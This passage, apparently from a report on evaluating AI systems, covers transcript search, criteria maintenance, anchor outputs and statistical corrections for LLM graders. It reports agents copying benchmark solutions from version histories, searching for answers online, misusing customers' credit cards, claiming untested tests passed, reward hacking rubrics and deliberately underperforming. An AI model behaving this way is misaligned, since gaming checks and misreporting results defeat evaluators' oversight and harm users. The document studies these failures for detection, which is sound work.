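These experiments suggest that a reviewer filling in a detailed form, with 15 boxes to tick for example, may notice less of what the form leaves out. It seems sensible for her to read the output once without the form and write down anything odd before she starts scoring, but the experiments with scans didn't test this, and reading a document is different from searching an image.

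In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either an examination finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television show *Doctor Who*. Developers could test their own reviewers in a similar way, by planting an oddity that no criterion mentions to see whether reviewers notice more than the errors they expect.

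### Searching transcripts for the unexpected

Models can read far more than people can, but they also miss things that nobody has told them to look for. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's search of a project's version history, where the agent could find the correct solution to its task. The model described the search as routine and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

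Zhong and colleagues therefore leave the judgement to a person and use models only to decide what she should look at. Their software, Hodoscope, compares groups of agent runs, such as runs by different models on the same benchmark. It works in four steps:

1. It splits each run into single actions, such as opening a file or running a command.
2. A model summarises what each action did and why, without details specific to the task.
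3. The software converts the summaries into points on a map, so that similar actions lie close together.
4. It highlights areas of the map where one group has many more actions than the others, and a person reads a few actions from each area.

For the third and fourth steps, the software estimates how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

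difference = density in this group − average density in the other groups

If one model often searches the version history and the others rarely do, that part of the map stands out, even though nobody has described the behaviour as cheating. The researchers can notice it without a criterion, as long as they have a suitable group to compare with.

The method found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its designers have removed. The deleted code was still in the version history, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others lost two each, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the smaller drops. MiniMax-M2.5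 also took nearly four times as long after the fix, which supports the researchers' view that it had been taking a shortcut.

Zhong and colleagues also tested Hodoscope on two known problems. The table gives the number of actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case.

| Benchmark | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can't be solved honestly | 4 | 91 |
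| SWE-bench, with solutions left in the version history | 3 | 29 |

On this basis, the researchers claim that the method cuts review work by a factor of 6 to 23. The comparison assumes that the reader recognises misbehaviour on sight, because the researchers used fixed rules to find the first case. A reader who doesn't know the exploit might miss it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

None of the three problems was rare. Reading actions in random order would have found each one in fewer than 100 actions on average. A failure in 1 of 1,000 outputs is much harder to find, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. Hodoscope also loses much of its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often. It quickly finds common exploits that differ between models, but there is not yet evidence that it can find rare ones.

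Other researchers use models to describe problems as well as locate them. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a model to help inspect records from 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. They found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others that misused credit cards when booking flights. A test that checks only whether the booking is correct could easily miss the credit card misuse, which would matter a lot to the customer.

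*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) automates a social science method in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a list. Several models take different roles and quote the steps of a run that support each category. The analysis stops at saturation, when further material adds nothing new. This is a reasonable stopping rule for common behaviour, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in a set of 300, so 300 runs without a new category don't rule it out.

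### Turning a discovery into a criterion

Once a search has revealed a failure, experts can write a criterion for it and apply it to every output. *TraceDance* (2026) did this with real sessions of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. It set aside 20,000 sessions, used a model to extract potentially undesirable behaviour from them, and used a stronger model to group similar findings. People then chose which groups to keep and reviewed the definitions and examples. This produced a list of 28 behaviours, such as claiming that tests passed without running them, or repeating a failed step without changing anything.

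The developers kept only behaviour that recurred and that they could locate from visible events in the record. These requirements are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude the rare and hidden failures that are hardest to find by other means.

Criteria based on earlier findings can also have gaps. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM grader built to detect refusals in cybersecurity tests. A search for words such as "sorry" had missed many refusals, so the team defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The grader assigned the same category as a human researcher 99% of the time. But when the team went through the results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was impossible. The definition of indirect refusal hadn't mentioned this, so they added it. As with PaperBench, close agreement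 with a person couldn't show that the criteria were incomplete.

Dubois and colleagues recommend two ways to catch such gaps. The grader can have an "other" category, with an explanation, for cases that fit none of the definitions. Evaluators can also read a sample of the outputs that the grader didn't flag. Reading a sample is safer, because the "other" category works only if the grader assigns the odd cases to it. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of METR and of the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes, say that much current knowledge about these methods comes from informal experience.

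More specific criteria don't always improve detection. Zhong and colleagues told LLM graders to look for cheating, with and without six examples that Hodoscope had helped the researchers find. They measured the share of cheating runs each grader caught while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. Adding the examples raised that share from 36.3% to 43.7% for GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 86.0% to 58.0% for the more capable GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus on particular tricks and miss others. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one benchmark, using examples they had picked by hand. A developer who adds a criterion for a newly discovered failure should still check whether the grader has become worse at finding the old ones.

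All these searches also depend on the failure leaving a trace in the record. In MALT, access to a model's written reasoning did little to help detect cheating, because cheating shows up in the code. But it was essential for detecting deliberate underperformance, because a model that performs badly on purpose can produce the same output as a less capable one. METR warns that some underperformance may not be detectable from records. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

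## Keeping criteria and reviewers up to date as systems change

Evaluators need to maintain existing criteria as well as add new ones for newly discovered failures. Criteria that experts approved long ago can turn out to be wrong, and even sound ones become less informative as systems improve.

### Errors that surface late

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove defective tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Many defective tests remained, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In February 2026, the company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the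 tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test suite worked only if the new code contained a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. An audit of failures also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass them.

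Faulty tests matter more as systems improve. If a system fails 70% of the tasks, most of its failures are probably caused by the system's own errors. By early 2026 the best system failed only 19.1%, so faulty tests could account for most of its failures.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, working five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

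OpenAI has an interest here, because overly strict tests lower its own models' scores. However, an independent audit of the whole set, described on the LessWrong forum page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The figures are compatible, because OpenAI also counts tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and without those their figure would be about 25%. The auditor reported the problems to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

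Answer keys written by experts have the same weakness. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changes raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. The original scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics each could do.

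### Reaching the top and learning the test

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As systems approach the maximum score, the gaps between their scores shrink, and the systems become harder to tell apart. Developers can add harder cases or stricter criteria, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

A model can also score highly because it saw the solutions in training. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later release. Knowledge of the original solution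 had helped the model guess what a flawed test required.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that the models remembered, so it is unclear how far memorization raised their scores.

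Models can also find answers during a test, as they did on Commit0. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

Keeping criteria private reduces the first risk, but it also stops outsiders from checking them. If Canvas Medical releases its clinical-note rubrics as planned, they could end up in the training data of future models. The company could publish some of them and keep the rest for its own tests.

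### Training on the criteria

Developers sometimes use evaluation criteria to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rubric is then no longer an independent check on the model.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model in this way on medical and scientific questions. Three leading models judged its answers against those of the original model. In the medical run with the more accurate of two graders, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

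| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the second kind than before. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether a different balance of criteria would have prevented the decline.

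A less accurate grader made things worse. Early in training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three judges rejected 39% of the passes on criteria that the model had newly learned to meet. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the more accurate grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

These results are limited because the judges were models, an automated generator wrote the rubrics, and the researchers trained each setup only once. Still, the judges preferred the shorter answers, even though LLM judges usually favour long ones.

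*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar experiment that used physicians' criteria for testing. Training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and the training never used, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include stating clearly that the user needs emergency care. After training, the model's answers were four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" exceeded 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

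Cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the second score, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The researchers blame adding up points, which lets easy advice about drinking water offset a missed emergency. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them, recovered about a third of the loss. An LLM did the scoring here too. The problem didn't appear everywhere, since LLM judges preferred the trained models in general dialogue and writing.

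Training on rubrics can produce improvements that people recognise. In the study by Goel and colleagues, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70% of comparisons. The researchers had chosen the version from training step 100, before the grader used in training became unreliable. On feasibility, however, the experts preferred the trained model's plans only 36.4% of the time, partly because those plans were more needlessly complex.

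Developers who train a system on a rubric therefore need other evidence to test it, such as expert review or criteria kept out of training. A team that keeps adjusting a system's instructions until its rubric score goes up probably faces the same risk, though it builds more slowly.

### Changing the grader

Scores can also change when developers replace the LLM grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this by having the old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations, and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed.

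| Old and new grader | Change in average score | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% would happen even if the same grader scored the proposals twice. The new Mistral version had a different problem, which was that it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a developer who read only the comments might not have noticed. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread in scores, and the problem didn't occur when the same model graded code reviews.

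Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader with about 200 calls on known material before using it. If only the average score has changed, developers can convert old scores to the new scale. If the new grader ranks outputs in a different order, they have to rescore the old outputs, because no conversion can correct for that. If it gives nearly everything the same score, they shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, although the thresholds also gave sensible results on two further pairs of graders.

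Newer graders aren't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model and successive releases of another on four datasets. Only the step from the smallest model to the next size up produced a clear gain.

A company can also change a model without renaming it or telling customers. To detect this, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every grader rescore the same 12 essays at several points in the study. One provider stopped offering its model partway through, so the study lacks that grader's scores for the English essays. Developers who run an open model themselves avoid both problems.

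### How review ages

A physician who reads each draft can reject a new kind of error without rewriting any criteria. But her standards can change without a record of when or why. Participants in the EvalGen study reinterpreted their criteria within a single session, and a year of reviewing offers many more occasions for criteria drift. As drafts improve, she may begin to reject notes for faults she used to let pass. She may also get so used to a recurring flaw that she stops objecting to it.

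Reviewers also leave, and their replacements may judge outputs differently. Suppose three physicians each review a third of the notes, and one is replaced by a colleague whose pass rate is 10 percentage points higher. The team's pass rate rises by 3.3 points even though the system hasn't changed. Training the new physician on old cases may narrow the difference without removing it.

A pass rate of 80% in January and 80% in July could therefore describe two systems of quite different quality.

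### Anchor outputs

Evaluators can measure such shifts by mixing a fixed set of old outputs, called anchor outputs, into every round of scoring. The anchors never change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the scorer. Participants in the study of AI research ideas likewise rated an unchanged control idea twice.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this method on LLM graders, using a set of outputs that people had already scored. When a new model version replaced the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When the grader received stricter instructions, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Li also tried the common practice of running a significance test after every new score. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.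 Evaluators who use ordinary tests should decide in advance when to run them.

The same reasoning applies to human reviewers. Suppose physicians review 400 new notes in January and another 400 in July, after an update to the system. In both rounds they also review the same 200 anchor notes, without knowing which ones they are.

| Notes accepted | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New notes | 320 of 400 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 0 points |
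| Anchors | 150 of 200 (75%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | −15 points |

The physicians have become stricter by about 15 points. If they are equally strict with the new notes, the estimated change in the system is:

0 − (−15) = +15 points

The system has improved, although its pass rate has stayed the same. If the physicians rejected 40 anchors they had previously accepted and accepted 10 they had previously rejected, the estimate's margin of error is about 9 points, so the improvement could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

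The subtraction works only if the anchors resemble the new notes. In Zhang and Yang's study, the new Gemma grader was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a specially constructed anchor set but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals. Physicians might also become stricter about an error that occurs only in the new notes, and the anchors wouldn't reveal that. Evaluators should replace some anchors from time to time, scoring old and new ones together for at least one round so that scores stay comparable across periods.

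Reviewers may also remember an anchor or recognise the style of an older version, so leaving months between rounds helps. If the team has changed, comparing the marks of the physicians who stayed shows how much of the shift came from changing standards and how much from new people.

### A maintenance routine

Every score should have a version number that identifies the criteria, their weights, the grader and its instructions. Epoch's changelog is a good example. It lists the date of the FrontierMath revision and the number of problems corrected or removed, and the first version remains available.

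It also helps to agree in advance on what will trigger a revision. Reasonable triggers include:

- Reviewers find a serious failure that no criterion covers.
- Strong systems keep failing the same item, which may mean that the item is wrong.
- A large share of outputs receive full marks.
- One group of scores falls while the total rises. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, observed this in models trained on rubrics.
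- The usual grader's scores rise while a stronger grader's scores fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this check every 20 training steps, because a constant bias in either grader can't make the two move apart.
- The task itself changes, for example because doctors have adopted a new treatment guideline.

Criteria may need frequent revision during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that models improved more when the researchers kept adding criteria drawn from the models' current outputs than when they used only the original human-written criteria.

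After revising the criteria, developers should rescore stored outputs under the new version and publish both sets of scores. For example, they would do this after adding a criterion against attributing a relative's illness to the patient, an error both systems sometimes make.

| | Criteria 1.0 | Criteria 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 82 | 74 |
| New system | 90 | 85 |

If the developers had published only the scores from the criteria in use at the time, readers would have seen a rise from 82 to 85. When the same version of the criteria is used throughout, the improvement is much larger, at 8 or 11 points depending on the version. The developers should keep the same grader for this comparison, because a change of grader could look like an effect of the new criterion.

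Evaluators can rescore stored outputs after correcting an answer key, but if they change the task itself, such as by correcting a question, they need to run each system again, and older systems may no longer be available. Epoch published new FrontierMath scores for a selection of notable models first, with others to follow.

### The labour that recurs

Upkeep can take a lot of expert time. In an audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, which comes to 1,430 reviews, or 715 hours if each took half an hour. AI agents can do some of this work, but in that audit they found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, particularly where the tests were too lenient.

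For the clinical notes, the cost model gives a rough comparison between reviewing outputs and maintaining rubrics. At 3 minutes a note, reviewing the sample takes about 53 hours per version, and 200 anchors add 10 hours, for a total of 63. Rewriting all the rubrics used for scoring would take about 486 hours, so upkeep takes as long as review if about 13% of the rubrics need rewriting for every version. If only 2% do, upkeep takes about 10 hours. If each review takes 6 minutes, the break-even point rises to 26%. A single rubric for all visits would need far less upkeep, since one edit would cover every case.

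Fixed criteria also make old outputs easier to rescore. An LLM grader can rescore every note from one version for about $1,400, whereas physicians would have to reread the whole sample.

However, fixed criteria are easier to neglect, because software keeps producing scores from them after they become outdated, whereas expert review produces no scores once the reviewers stop working. SWE-bench Verified had been in wide use for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit.

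## Using reviewed samples to correct automated scores

If an LLM grader is too lenient, its average score stays too high however many outputs it scores. Experts set the standard, so their average doesn't have this error, but it is imprecise unless they review many outputs. Developers can combine the two by having experts review a small sample of the outputs the grader scored. They then measure the average difference between the grader's scores and the experts' scores, and adjust the grader's average for all the outputs by that amount.

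### Prediction-powered inference

The main method of this kind takes its name from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, who developed it for many kinds of statistics. For a simple average, survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator. It has four steps:

1. The grader scores all N outputs.
2. Experts review a random sample of n outputs, preferably without seeing the grader's scores.
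3. The developers subtract the grader's score from the expert's score on each reviewed output and average the differences.
4. They add that average difference to the grader's average for all N outputs.

corrected average = grader's average on N outputs + average of (expert's score − grader's score) on n outputs

variance = (variance of the differences) / n + (variance of the grader's scores) / N

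Suppose the grader passes 78% of 10,000 draft notes, and physicians review 300 of them.

| | Physician passes | Physician fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 203 | 31 | 234 |
| Grader fails | 14 | 52 | 66 |
| Total | 217 | 83 | 300 |

The grader and the physicians disagree on 45 notes, or 15%. The grader passes 17 more notes than the physicians do, so it overstates the pass rate by 5.7 percentage points. Subtracting this from 78% gives a corrected pass rate of 72.3%.

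For pass-or-fail scores, the variance of the differences is the disagreement rate minus the square of the grader's net bias, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is therefore:

√((0.15 − 0.057²) / 300 + (0.78 × 0.22) / 10,000) ≈ 0.0225, or 2.25 points

The 300 physician reviews alone would give a standard error of 2.6 points, and adding the grader's scores reduces it to 2.25. Without the grader, physicians would have to review about 395 notes to reach the same standard error, so using its scores saves about 95 reviews.

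Both methods give 72.3% here because the grader passes 78% of the sampled notes and 78% of all notes. But the physicians might have drawn an easier sample, in which the grader passes 81% of the notes and they pass 75.3%. The reviews alone would then give 75.3%, but the corrected rate would still be 72.3%, because the difference of 5.7 points is subtracted from the grader's 78% pass rate on all notes. The corrected rate is more precise because it uses the grader's scores to adjust for how easy the sample is compared with the rest.

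Developers can correct a grader's scores without knowing why they are wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a student who compares two versions of a feedback tool using a grader that is biased towards long texts. One version writes shorter feedback, so the grader scores it too low. The student labels 15 outputs from each version by hand and uses the labels to correct the scores, which accounts for the bias even though the student never discovers it. With so few human labels, the correction will be imprecise.

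Each system needs its own correction, because a grader can be generous to one system and harsh to another. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that in the worst case, a grader that agrees with experts 85% of the time could misrank two systems whose true scores are almost 30 points apart. This can happen when the systems are better than the grader. If a system stops making a mistake that the grader also makes, the grader marks the correct answer as wrong, and the system's score falls.

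### Why the gain is modest, and how weighting raises it

The correction replaces the variance of the physicians' verdicts with the variance of the differences between those verdicts and the grader's scores, plus a small term for the grader's scores. In the example, the variance is 0.20 for the verdicts and 0.147 for the differences, so the correction makes the estimate only somewhat more precise. Automatically scoring an unlimited number of notes would lower the standard error only from 2.25 to 2.21 points. A better grader would help much more. If it disagreed with the physicians on only 5% of the notes, with no net bias, the 300 reviews would give as precise an estimate as more than 1,000 reviews without the correction.

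A worse grader can do harm. If it disagreed with the physicians on 25% of the notes with no net bias, the differences would vary more than the verdicts do, and the corrected rate would be less precise than the reviews alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the grader's scores a weight, λ:

corrected average = experts' average on n outputs + λ × (grader's average on N outputs − grader's average on n outputs)

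A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the grader's scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, even if the grader is biased.

The best weight depends on how well the grader's verdict predicts the physician's. In the example, physicians pass 86.8% of the notes that the grader passes and 21.2% of those it fails, a gap of about 66 points. If the grader's pass rate is 3 points higher in the sample than across all notes, the physicians' pass rate in the sample is probably about 2 points too high. The original method would subtract the full 3 points. After a small adjustment for the limited number of automated scores, the best weight is 0.64. The standard error falls to 2.07 points, and the grader's scores now add as much precision as about 170 extra reviews would.

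Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic conclude that, for large samples, the weighted method is essentially never worse than using the labels alone. Developers usually have to estimate the weight from the reviewed outputs, and with only a few dozen outputs the estimate can be poor enough to cancel any gain.

A gain in precision may not save much money. At the prices assumed earlier, 5 cents to grade a note and $5 to review one, grading 10,000 notes costs $500. Avoiding 170 reviews would save $850, for a net saving of $350. The unweighted method would save slightly less than $500 in reviews, so it would not cover the cost of grading. The correction is most useful when developers need the automated scores anyway, for example to compare two versions visit by visit.

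### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction of this kind could achieve. They define the gain as the factor by which the automated scores multiply the effective number of labels. With unlimited automated scores, the largest possible gain is:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's and the experts' scores. In the example, ρ² is 0.37, so the gain can't exceed 1.58 and 300 reviews are worth at most about 475.

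If an automated grader agrees with experts no more often than the tested system succeeds at its task, correcting the grader's scores with expert-reviewed samples can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

The reason is that a good system has few failures, and the grader's mistakes are then at least as common as the failures the developers want to count. Suppose experts would fail 10 of every 100 outputs, and the grader agrees with them on 90. The gain depends on which mistakes it makes:

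| Grader's behaviour on 100 outputs, 10 of them bad | Agreement with experts | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 1.00 |
| Fails 5 bad outputs and 5 good ones | 90% | 1.25 |
| Fails all 10 bad outputs and 10 good ones | 90% | 1.80 |

In the last case the grader catches every bad output, but an output it fails is as likely to be good as bad, so experts still have to establish what share of the failures are real. The table also shows why a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee savings.

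The proof assumes that experts review a simple random sample, that each score is pass or fail, that the correction is right on average, and that the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the grader gives a probability instead of a verdict.

The limit on the gain rises above 2 if the grader is more accurate than the system. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the system could in principle give a gain of 4. In the worked example, the grader is wrong on 15% of the notes and the system fails on 28%, but the gain still can't exceed 1.58. If the system's pass rate rose to 90% and the grader's agreement stayed at 85%, the grader would make more mistakes than the system, and the limit of 2 would apply.

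Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. It stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities instead of verdicts raised the gains, and one was slightly above 2 for a moderately weaker model. These models are now old, but the limit depends on how the grader compares with the system being tested, so replacing both with newer models doesn't remove it.

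The gain can be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task, for example because the grader has the official answer. Expert-written criteria might also make judging easier by turning a hard judgement into a series of simple checks.

### Later tests

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested newer models with a different correction. They estimate how often the grader accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and work back to the true rate:

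true rate = (acceptance rate − acceptance of wrong answers) / (acceptance of correct answers − acceptance of wrong answers)

In the clinical-note example, the grader accepts 93.5% of the notes that physicians pass and 37.3% of those they fail. The formula gives (78 − 37.3) / (93.5 − 37.3), or about 72%. When these two rates are close, dividing by their difference magnifies any error in the estimates, so a grader that accepts nearly everything is of little use for this correction, even if it is usually right.

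Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Correcting the automated scores took fewer human labels than random review for only 6 of the 56 grader-system pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The largest gain, 1.45, came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as reviewing the answers directly.

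These results support the view that savings are largest when a strong model grades a weak one. They don't directly test prediction-powered inference, which also uses the experts' pass rate on the sample and so should rarely do worse than the expert labels alone. Choi and colleagues also left out the cost of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to study the grader, so their method would do worse in practice.

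*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that corrected automated grading beats human review only under some conditions. The advantage grows with the grader's accuracy and is greatest when about half of the outputs pass, so it is likely to be smaller for a system that already passes 95% of the time.

### Using the scores to choose the sample

Developers can also use the grader's scores before the review, to make the sample resemble the whole set. In the example, they could draw exactly 234 notes at random from those the grader passed and 66 from those it failed, so that both groups have the same share as among all 10,000. If physicians pass the same proportions as before, the estimate is:

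0.78 × 86.8% + 0.22 × 21.2% ≈ 72.3%

The standard error is 2.05 points, about the same as with the weighted correction. The estimate contains only the physicians' verdicts, and nobody has to choose a weight.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses of the scores on data that people had already labelled. They hid the labels and revealed only those that each method called for. Some of the data recorded which of two responses people preferred. The rest came from AttributedQA, in which 19 systems answer the same 1,000 questions and people judge whether the cited evidence supports each answer.

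Sampling proportionally from ten groups of items with similar scores gave most of the benefit. Without these groups, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and typically about twice as high on AttributedQA. After grouping, the best possible fixed linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. The researchers calculated this correction using all the labels, so a real evaluation would gain less. Correction reduced the error much more on ungrouped samples, which suggests that grouping and correction mostly use the same information.

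Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled 200 of them. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.46 points, whereas a simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because much of the reviewing went to tiny groups. The stated confidence didn't have to be accurate for proportional sampling to work, as long as it separated answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely.

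### Selective review

With proportional sampling, experts mostly review outputs that the grader probably scored correctly. Developers may prefer to send them the outputs on which graders disagree or have low confidence. Experts still need to review a random sample of the rest, because graders can also be wrong when they agree or have high confidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

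Suppose two graders score the 10,000 notes, and physicians review 300, mostly ones on which the graders disagree.

| Graders' verdicts | Share of all notes | Notes reviewed | Physicians pass | Notes each review represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 70% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 140 |
| Both fail | 15% | 50 | 7 (14%) | 30 |
| Split | 15% | 200 | 90 (45%) | 7.5 |

The physicians pass 142 of the 300 notes, or 47%, but this badly understates the system's quality because the sample is full of doubtful cases. The developers have to weight each group by its share of all notes:

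0.70 × 90% + 0.15 × 14% + 0.15 × 45% ≈ 72%

The first row also shows that about 700 of the 10,000 notes pass both graders but would fail physician review. If the physicians had read only the disputed notes, they would have seen none of these.

However, this sample estimates the average poorly. Its standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample and 2.0 for a proportional one. The largest group is represented by only 50 reviews, so a single verdict there moves the estimate by 1.4 points. Concentrating on disputed notes makes sense for correcting individual verdicts or finding badly worded criteria, but a sample less heavily weighted toward them is better for estimating the average.

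One way to decide which outputs to sample more often is to predict where the grader will be wrong. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that samples texts in proportion to their predicted error and mixes in 10% uniform sampling for stability. The best-supported estimate of the benefit is modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), selective labelling needed 15% to 28% fewer expert labels than uniform random sampling to reach the same error on four benchmarks. A 28% saving would reduce 300 reviews to 216. The researchers calculated these savings from the reduction in error and did not measure reviewers' working time.

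The saving might be smaller compared with a better alternative. Liu and colleagues tested RobustASI, a published method that picks individual outputs for review. Its error was lower than that of its uniform-sampling version for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but lower than that of simple proportional sampling from score groups for only four.

Selective review can also increase error when the grader is overconfident. Liu and colleagues tried distributing 250 human labels so that groups of answers received more if their automated scores implied more uncertainty. This halved the squared error for one system, because people had given the same verdict to every answer in the five lowest-scoring groups, so labels there were wasted. It raised the error by 71.7% for another system. The scores in that system's top group were close to 1, so the method cut the group's labels from 25 to five, although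 people accepted only 77% of those answers.

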